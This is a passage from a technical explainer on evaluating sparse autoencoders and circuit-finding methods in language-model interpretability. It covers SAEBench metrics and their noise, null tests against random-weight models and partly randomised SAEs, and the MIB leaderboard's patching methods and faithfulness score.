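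The last two metrics grew out of Marks's experiment with biographies, in which SAE latents removed gender information from a classifier of occupations. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), the researchers train a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They set the latents most related to gender to zero, and test the classifier on a balanced set of men and women from both professions. The score is

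$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.95, the SAE would have removed 40% of the damage done by the bias.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. The researchers train one probe for each of five professions, including attorney and dentist, then set the latents most important for one profession to zero and see which probes get worse. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of probe $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy without the latents for profession $i$, the score is

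$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \text{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \text{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If removing the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 0.25 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.03 on average, those latents contribute a difference of 0.22 to the TPP score. SCR and TPP scores depend on how many latents the researchers remove. Karvonen and colleagues tried removing between 5 and 500, and used 20 for their main results because a person could still inspect that many by hand.

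### The case for Matryoshka SAEs

SAEBench's main finding is that Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, reconstruct worse than the leading designs but do better on most of its other metrics. At an L0 of 40 to 200, the range most people use, they had the best scores on five of the eight metrics: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Researchers who looked only at the old reconstruction curve would have rejected the design that did best at detecting concepts and keeping them apart.

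In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) later found much the same pattern in SAEs they trained themselves. These are their scores for two SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of about 80, both trained on 500 million tokens. BatchTopK SAEs fix the average number of active latents.

| Metric | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.990 | 0.987 |
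| Automated interpretability | 0.831 | 0.820 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.731 | 0.782 |
| Absorption (higher is better) | 0.750 | 0.980 |
| RAVEL | 0.584 | 0.607 |
| Unlearning | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| SCR, 20 latents removed | 0.261 | 0.433 |
| TPP, 20 latents removed | 0.019 | 0.091 |

When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and automated interpretability improved for every design, but absorption and SCR got worse for most of them. Matryoshka SAEs got only slightly worse on absorption and generally improved on SCR. The likely explanation is that a general latent splits into many specific ones in a larger dictionary, and the Matryoshka design forces some latents to stay general.

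The advantage often disappears at an L0 above 200, and on SCR it didn't show up at all in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, and it would mean the result depends on the model as well as the SAE.

### Running the same test twice

David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). The six were sparse probing, RAVEL, automated interpretability, SCR, TPP and "sae-probes". The last is a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, and it was added to the suite after SAEBench was published.

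His first test scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. The seed affects things like which texts and latents the evaluation samples. Because the SAE stays the same, any difference between the scores is noise. SAEBench was designed to be reproducible, but fixing the seed only repeats the same noise in every run.

The spread of the five scores shows how large a gap between two SAEs has to be before it means anything. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between two independent scores varies more than either score does, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. If $s$ were known exactly, 95% of the differences between two equally good SAEs would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,s$, or about $2.77s$. But an estimate from five runs could easily be too low, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from the t-distribution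 with four degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

These are some of the results:

| Metric | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest trustworthy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
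| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP scores with 50 latents removed average 0.094, and two SAEs must differ by 0.083 before one run of each can show which is better. A competing SAE would therefore have to nearly double the average score. RAVEL's final score is very stable, although the two scores it averages are not. The trained mask apparently strikes a slightly different balance each time, changing more facts in one run and protecting more in another, and these differences largely cancel out in the average.

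Averaging several runs helps. By the same formula, five runs of each SAE bring the multiplier down from 3.93 to about 1.5. (The paper gives 1.0, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

Most of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs holds up when test noise is taken into account. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, their leads on sparse probing (0.051), RAVEL (0.023) and SCR (0.172) are all larger than the noise. Their TPP lead of 0.072 is only slightly above the noise threshold, which the formula puts at 0.063 for 20 latents. BatchTopK's lead of 0.011 on automated interpretability is too small to distinguish from noise. However, these thresholds come from a different SAE, and they don't include the added variation from retraining the same design with a new seed.

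### Scores that fall during training

A metric of SAE quality should usually improve as the SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's final score improved, but SCR and TPP with 500 latents removed got worse for all four SAEs.

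This alone wouldn't worry a careful user, because nobody can inspect 500 latents by hand, and Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their comparisons become unreliable at that number. But TPP also fell for all four SAEs when 50 latents were removed. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when only 10 were removed, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, which is a lot for a score that is often around 0.2 or 0.3.

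Ghosh and colleagues found a more extreme case when they varied the amount of training data. On Qwen3-8B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.273 on SCR with 20 latents removed. The same design trained on 500 million tokens had slightly better reconstruction but scored −0.012, so removing the latents that supposedly carried the bias made the classifier slightly worse.

One objection to this test is that more training may really make some things worse. Training pushes SAEs towards absorption, and in experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, ReLU SAEs trained on the full data scored 0.098 lower on the absorption metric than those trained on 1% of it. If concepts become more tangled as reconstruction improves, a good measure of disentanglement should fall. The falling scores are therefore a warning sign, but determining whether SCR is wrong requires SAEs whose quality is already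 known.

### Where a perfect SAE ranks

Chanin checked the tests using SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with known features. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs and made a perfect one by giving it the true directions and strengths of 4,096 features. Then he built artificial versions of the tests. In sparse probing, for example, the concept might be "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both active". Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so he couldn't test them this way.

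With 10 latents removed, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Among the trained SAEs, the scores still roughly followed true dictionary quality, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 means two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other). With 500 latents removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

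The audit gives no explanation for this, but the fixed number of removals probably plays a part. A perfect SAE has one latent for the unwanted concept, so the other nine latents the test removes must represent other things. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten latents benefits from every removal. The more latents the test removes, the more it would favour SAEs that spread concepts out, which fits the change from 0.65 to −0.64.

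TPP did worse. With 10 latents removed, its correlation with true quality was −0.03. On features that the SAEs were too small to represent, where a good metric should have shown no correlation, it was 0.42. Karvonen and colleagues had also found, oddly, that SAEs trained on a model with random weights got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the finished model. They argued that scores from different models aren't comparable, which is fair, but the audit found the problem without changing the model.

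*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), which introduced SCR and TPP, reported that SCR, its bias-removal test, clearly separated SAEs of different designs and sparsities in every experiment. SCR does separate designs, but the artificial data shows that it doesn't always rank them correctly.

Sparse probing tracked true quality best, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 depending on the kind of concept and the number of latents. But its scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the quality of their dictionaries ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

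Probing also can't check whether an SAE's directions are right, which matters to anyone who wants to steer with it. Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent was active at the right times but pointed somewhere unrelated. The SAE's sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and its automated interpretability score at 0.790, because neither metric depends on the directions. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, which leaves RAVEL as the suite's main metric for testing what happens when someone changes the latents for related concepts.

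### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most papers compare designs that are much more alike than BatchTopK and Matryoshka. To imitate such a comparison, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested dictionaries sampled at each training step. He trained each version with three random seeds and scored all twelve SAEs repeatedly during training.

This let him divide the variance of each metric into a part that comes from the version, a part from the training seed, and a part from changes between checkpoints in the same run. The useful part is

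$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics passed 0.20 on the real SAEs. (He counted each setting, such as the number of latents removed, as a separate metric.) Four of the seven are basic statistics such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that are ever active. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's final score. So the metrics that best separate similar SAEs are mostly the kind that SAEBench was supposed to improve on.

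For sparse probing with one latent, the headline version in SAEBench, the share was 0.05, and the training seed accounted for 0.71. Each of the three seeds produced a different winner, but that would happen 38% of the time if the winners were drawn at random, so it is only an illustration. The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 on the four very different SAEs and 0.08 on the similar ones.

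The test is a little harsh. It counts real improvement during training as checkpoint variance, which lowers the share for metrics that track that improvement. The four versions may also be about equally good at representing concepts, in which case a metric should not separate them. But a researcher who trains each version once and runs the suite will still get a winner, without knowing whether the versions differ in quality.

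Of the concept-based metrics, the 113-dataset version of probing performs best. The differences in its scores between the four very different SAEs were 5 to 7 times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints. That ratio was about 3 to 4 for ordinary sparse probing and 14 for reconstruction error. Chanin credits the larger number of datasets and the way the metric tunes each probe. But Kantamneni and colleagues used these same datasets to show that SAE probes don't improve on ordinary ones, so the metric ranks SAEs on a task where people have little reason to use them.

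SAEs with similar scores can also have very different latents. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens. In one pair, the SAE trained on fewer tokens scored 0.352 on SCR and 0.815 on automated interpretability, and the other scored 0.354 and 0.821. But when they matched the latents of BatchTopK SAEs one to one, only 2.2% were close matches, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.7 both in what activates the latent and in its direction. With 50 million tokens, the figure rose to 29%.

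SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features, according to earlier work by Paulo and Belrose that the audit cites, so more data would not fully solve the problem. A researcher who bases a conclusion on a single latent should train a second SAE and check whether the latent appears there too, because its absence would not show in any of the eight benchmark scores.

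### Papers that claim small gains

The audit affects a lot of published evidence, since a typical paper on SAE design proposes a change to training and reports somewhat better scores. *Aligned Training* (2026) used SCR to show that its latents are useful as well as good at reconstruction. On Pythia-160M, its SAEs scored higher than standard ones at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, they scored slightly lower up to an L0 of about 110, and higher by a growing margin above that. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports improvements on sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

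Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing a range of sparsity levels because winning at many is better evidence than winning at one. If two designs were equally good and the noise were independent, one or the other would win at all six levels only about 3% of the time. But repetition only protects against noise. If SCR gives higher scores to messier dictionaries, as it sometimes does on artificial data, a design that produces them will win at every level. These SAEs may well be better, but their SCR and TPP scores are weak evidence of it.

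Reporting the whole suite creates a different problem, because a new design tested on eight metrics at six sparsity levels will nearly always score better on some of them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests its design this way and reports that the design "matches or improves several metrics", particularly absorption and RAVEL, while automated interpretability drops sharply at the lowest L0. The claim would be stronger if the researchers had said beforehand which metrics they expected to improve.

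A single benchmark result can be hard to judge. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports scores of 0.760 and 0.732 for sparse probing with one latent. The gap of 0.028 is below the audit's threshold of 0.035, but Chanin also reran the test on three other SAEs and found less noise. The same formula gives thresholds of 0.012 to 0.024 for those SAEs, which the gap would exceed. Neither calculation accounts for the training seed, which was the largest source of variation when he compared similar SAEs on this metric. With two or more latents, the paper's gap nearly vanishes (0.833 against 0.832 for two), so there is little reason to believe the difference is real.

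SAE designs may still have improved. Matryoshka SAEs lead by wide margins on absorption, which the audit didn't cover, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found them ahead on artificial data, where the right answer is known. Large differences like this are detectable despite the noise. But progress in machine learning often comes from adding up many small improvements, and the suite's single training run per design isn't enough to show which of those are real.

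The obvious remedy is to train more seeds, which doesn't take much compute. Training the twelve similar Matryoshka SAEs took about 36 hours on one H100, a standard data-centre chip. Scoring them took more compute because the audit ran the whole suite at many checkpoints, but most of that scoring would be unnecessary for a paper that reports only final scores.

### A benchmark without a judge

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) tries to fix a different weakness, the reliance of automated interpretability on another language model as a judge. It objects that such judges are biased and give different answers on different runs. The benchmark uses 5,000 pairs of short stories that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance about 1,000 subjects. The two stories in a pair describe opposites. In one pair, one story describes a supercomputer that maps the world's weather and cracks codes, and the other describes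 a "Null Device" that can't add two numbers.

The researchers run both stories through the language model and the SAE, and average each latent's value over all the tokens. This gives one list of averages per story, $V_1$ and $V_2$. The contrastive score is based on the latent that differs most between the two stories, and the independence score on the latent whose total for the pair differs most from its average $I_{\text{avg}}$ over all pairs. Leaving out a rescaling step, they are

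$$C = \max |V_1 - V_2|, \qquad I = \max |V_1 + V_2 - I_{\text{avg}}|$$

The final score is $C + I - 0.25\,S$, where $S$ penalizes having many active latents. The idea is that an interpretable SAE should have a latent that picks up the difference between the stories and one that responds more to their subject than to other subjects.

The evidence for CE-Bench is that it agrees with SAEBench. On 48 SAEs that already had automated interpretability scores, it put 77.3% of pairs in the same order as those scores, where guessing would get 50%, and the rank correlation was 0.71. But Gulko and colleagues chose the penalty weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on these same SAEs. Without the penalty, the figures were 70.1% and 0.55. Agreement on new SAEs is probably between the two sets of figures, but nobody has measured it. Gulko and colleagues also left out Matryoshka SAEs, which had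 no automated interpretability scores, so we don't know whether CE-Bench would rank highly the design that does best on the rest of SAEBench.

Agreement with automated interpretability is a weak test, because that metric barely separated the four very different SAEs in the audit. The judge's randomness is a small problem. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents five times, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.002, and choosing new latents each time doubled it to 0.004.

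CE-Bench also scores each pair of stories by its most responsive latents, so an SAE could score well with a few excellent latents and thousands of meaningless ones. Averaging over all latents instead lowered the agreement with SAEBench to 70.9%. CE-Bench's main advantage is that it takes few resources to run and gives the same score every time. Gulko and colleagues suggest using it as a quick filter while developing an SAE, with several other metrics for the final evaluation.

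## Can a method that has learned almost nothing score well?

In a null test, researchers run an evaluation on something they know to be meaningless. If the meaningless input scores as well as a real explanation, a high score on that evaluation is not enough to show that anyone has understood the model.

In 2009, neuroscientists ran a test of this kind by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations, and asking it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because the analysis checked a great many spots without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from interpretability, where many methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

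A method that fails a null test may still find something in a real model, just as the dead salmon study didn't show that living brains ignore emotions. But people need other evidence to know that the method has found something.

### Explaining a model with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of this test on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the classifier's decision. The researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input. This destroyed everything the classifier had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed a lot. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector,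 a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a classifier. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed.

Whether a method passes a sanity check can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained model looked different from its maps for a random model.

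In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they also used the trained models but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed all information about the text.

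A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage activated the latent. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction was also similar in many settings. The random versions did worse on the smallest models.

A random network hasn't learned any concepts, but different tokens still produce different activations in it. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that is active only on the word "file", which is easy to describe and easy to predict. Heap and colleagues measured how common such latents were by computing how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens:

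$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$. The entropy $H$ is 0 for a latent that is active on a single token and 3 for one that is equally active on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't show this rise. So this simple measurement could separate trained models from random ones, even though the standard scores couldn't.

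Researchers who worked on SAEs were not very alarmed. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that the three random-model latents he had seen in the paper's appendix were all single-token. The thread also quotes Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4. He blamed the evaluation methods and said he would "strongly bet" that the features from random networks were much worse. Others noted that Bricken and colleagues had already tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token latents and others they couldn't make sense of.

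These replies mostly agree with the paper. Its first version was titled "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", and the new title points to the metrics as the problem, as Gao did. If single-token latents are the easiest to describe, an SAE design could raise its average interpretability score just by learning more of them.

Heap and colleagues also suggest a more charitable reading, in which the SAE describes the random network correctly. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

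$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a sparse sum with the same $z$ and new directions. Text has a sparse structure of its own, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences, and this structure can survive a random layer. The SAE would then be finding real structure, but in the text, not in anything the model learned. The same could be true of some latents in a trained model.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

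Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE rather than the model. Before that, they tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Each activation was a vector of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 directions out of a possible 3,200. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so they had the right size and sparsity for the data.

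The researchers measured reconstruction by explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always predicting the average activation. The recovery measure compares each true feature with the latent closest to it in direction.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. A fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. Unlike BatchTopK, it keeps the same number of latents active on every input. TopK's result shows that the features could be recovered, so the other three designs failed at a task that was possible.

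In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, but the SAEs mainly recovered the most common features. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for 50 to 59% of all appearances, so the low recovery rates overstate how much the SAEs missed. The result with equal frequencies is stronger evidence that an SAE can reconstruct well using the wrong directions.

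Neither result is a good reason to prefer TopK for language models, where it showed no such advantage. The ranking of designs also changes between artificial tests. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last, although the SynthSAEBench paper had reported it as the best with its own settings.

### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three handicapped SAEs to compare with ordinary ones.

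- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change. The SAE can still learn when each latent should be active.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, so the SAE can't choose what each latent responds to. It can still learn the latents' directions and how strong a response must be to activate them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

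The SAEs were trained on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens per SAE. The table gives averages over three training seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma. Probing uses the single best latent for each concept, and causal editing is measured with SAEBench's RAVEL test. The last row is a floor for comparison.

| | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
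|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Guessing, or changing nothing | 0 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

An edit that does nothing still gets about 0.50 on RAVEL, because it scores about 0 for changing the targeted fact and 1 for leaving the others alone.

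The researchers also ran automated interpretability on 200 latents from each SAE. Soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.87 and ordinary ones 0.90; guessing would score 0.5. The handicapped SAEs even had latents for fairly abstract concepts, such as words that express kindness. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results for handicapped and ordinary SAEs as 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The 0.69 came from the frozen decoder, while the 0.87 and 0.73 came from the soft-frozen decoder. Using different baselines is fair when judging one metric at a time, because a single meaningless method with a high score is enough to discredit a metric. But no handicapped SAE matched the ordinary one on every metric. The soft-frozen decoder was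 0.06 behind on probing, and the frozen decoder was 0.17 behind on editing, so someone who looked at all the scores together would have noticed a problem with both.

The word "match" is also too strong. Across both models, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even with only three seeds. Causal editing is not very informative at the other two layers, where every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The ordinary SAEs there were barely better than an edit that does nothing, so a handicapped SAE could match them without editing well.

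Still, some of these gaps are uncomfortably small. Learning the directions improved the probing score by 0.029, less than the 0.051 difference between BatchTopK and Matryoshka on the same metric in the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues.

### Which baselines are really meaningless?

Chanin's audit showed that probing scores don't depend on the latents' directions. An SAE with a frozen decoder has random directions, but it has still learned when to activate its latents, which is what probing measures. Its probing score of 0.692 is therefore weak evidence that an SAE can do well on probing without learning.

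The frozen encoder is a better null for this metric. With random weights drawn from a uniform distribution, it scored 0.05 to 0.12 lower than the ordinary SAE in all six combinations of layer and design, so learning does improve the probing score. But at layer 12 of Gemma, the frozen encoder still achieved more than 60% of the ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of random latents, some will happen to track the concept. The salmon analysis also involved searching a very large number of candidates.

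For causal editing, the important baseline is the soft-frozen decoder, the only one that did as well as the ordinary SAE. The obvious objection is that it is allowed to learn. A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds like a tight limit, but it leaves a lot of room. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction, training can turn it into

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random $r$ is almost perpendicular to any particular feature, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training can choose $u$ to point at the feature, which gives the latent a similarity of about 0.6 with it. That is thirty times the typical value for a random direction.

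Korznikov and colleagues give two answers to this objection. The first is a calculation. For a given feature, the probability that any of the 73,728 latents can reach it exactly without exceeding the limit is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6, which may be enough for editing.

Their second answer is an experiment with tighter limits, which produced the scores for limits of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The row for 1.00 is the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, and they report its score separately. The second column follows from the geometry above.

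| Minimum similarity to the random start | Similarity a latent can reach with a chosen feature | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (ordinary SAE) | 1.00 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen decoder) | about 0.02 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The objection is largely right for causal editing. The causal editing score drops most in the last step, when the directions can't move at all, although Korznikov and colleagues stress how little the scores fall between 0.80 and 0.95. Even at 0.95, a latent can have a similarity of 0.31 with a feature, and this small amount of learning seems to produce most of the editing score.

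A narrower criticism of RAVEL still holds. An SAE can get full marks when every one of its directions is still mostly random, so a good score doesn't prove that the directions are accurate. This doesn't mean an SAE can pass RAVEL without learning anything. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Treating an explanation as an estimate

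*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general remedy, which is to treat an explanation the way a statistician treats an estimate. An explanation is then a simplified model that predicts the answers to questions about the network, such as what it would output if someone changed a certain activation. Researchers have to say which questions they care about, what form an explanation may take (a circuit or a linear probe, for instance), and how they measure errors. The quality of an explanation $e$ is its average error over the questions $q$:

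$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two answers are.

Even with better statistics, several explanations may fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Suppose a researcher tests a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. The circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B both reproduce the network perfectly. More data of the same kind won't settle which is right, and preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help because they are the same size. But if the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the B-only circuit predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way, so the correct explanation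 has to include both components.

The proposal also turns the null test into a significance test. Researchers apply the same method to $B$ randomised networks and count how many score at least as well as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

A standard result is that probes on trained BERT can predict the sentiment of film reviews. These probes beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. The probes on random versions may work by picking up which words are present, as AxBench's bag-of-words classifier does.

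Comparing trained layers with random ones can reveal real learning. In Pythia-160M, a probe can partly predict a place's latitude and longitude from the vectors for its name, before any layer has processed them. Passing those vectors through random layers makes the predictions worse, while the later trained layers give clearly better predictions than random ones. Comparing the probe only with guessing would have credited those layers with information that was already in their input.

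Under the proposal, a benchmark would have to report more than one number per method. For probing with one latent, SAEBench could report the ordinary SAE's 0.721 together with its standard deviation of 0.026 over training seeds and the frozen encoder's 0.638. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* has already measured the noise from rerunning the tests. The benchmark would also have to state what the score is evidence for, which in this case is that some latent tracks the concept, not that the model uses it. And it should report whether very different explanations get the same score. Ghosh and colleagues found SAEs with nearly equal scores and few latents in common, so naming one of them the winner hides the fact that the scores give no reason to prefer its latents to the other's.

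Many of these checks take little compute because researchers can randomise a network or shuffle labels without training a new language model. Checks on SAEs take more because each null needs its own training run. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three handicapped versions of any new design, which would take about 36 hours on one A100 chip at about 12 hours each. The significance test needs at least 20 null runs to get a p-value below 0.05, which would take about ten days on the same chip.

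## What happened when circuit-finding methods were ranked on a public leaderboard?

Researchers used to test each new circuit-finding method with tasks and scores they chose themselves, often on only one or two models. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced fixed tasks, fixed scores and two public leaderboards. Entrants upload what they have found, and a server scores it on test prompts they never see.

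One leaderboard ranks methods for circuit localization, which means finding the connections a model uses for a task. The other ranks methods for causal variable localization, which means finding where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

Two of the four main tasks were already popular. These are the "Alice and Bob" name task and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. Mueller and colleagues added the other two because hardly anyone had studied them, and methods developed on the same few tasks may not work elsewhere. One consists of multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states. The other is ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a hard version.

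The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark skips tasks that a model can't do, since there would be no mechanism to find. For example, GPT-2 gets 92% on the name task but 3% on the easy science questions.

Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual, a similar prompt that usually has a different answer. If the counterfactual replaces one of the names with a random name, the circuit only has to explain why the model ranks the right name above a random one.

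### Patching and its shortcuts

The direct way to find a circuit is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. A researcher replaces a single connection's value with its value from the counterfactual run and measures the change in the logit difference $m$, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the counterfactual's answer. Each connection needs a separate run, which is too slow for large models.

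Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the activation on the original prompt and $a'$ is the activation on the counterfactual. The estimate is exact only if $m$ changes in a straight line between them. Suppose $m$ rises one-for-one with $a$ until $a$ reaches 1 and is flat after that, and patching moves $a$ from 3 to 0. The true effect is a drop of 1, but the estimated effect is zero because the slope at 3 is zero.

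Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope over several points along the path. In the example, the slope is 1 on a third of the path and 0 on the rest, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying by −3 gives the correct drop of 1. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses a single slope for each connection, while EAP-IG averages the slope over several points, five in MIB. One variant of EAP-IG takes its points between the two prompts' input vectors, and the other takes them between activations inside the network.

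Mask optimization gives every connection an adjustable weight, then trains the weights to keep the model's output the same while switching off as many connections as possible.

### Two scores for a circuit

To score a method, MIB builds circuits of ten sizes from its ranking, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It replaces everything outside the circuit with counterfactual activations and computes the faithfulness

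$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

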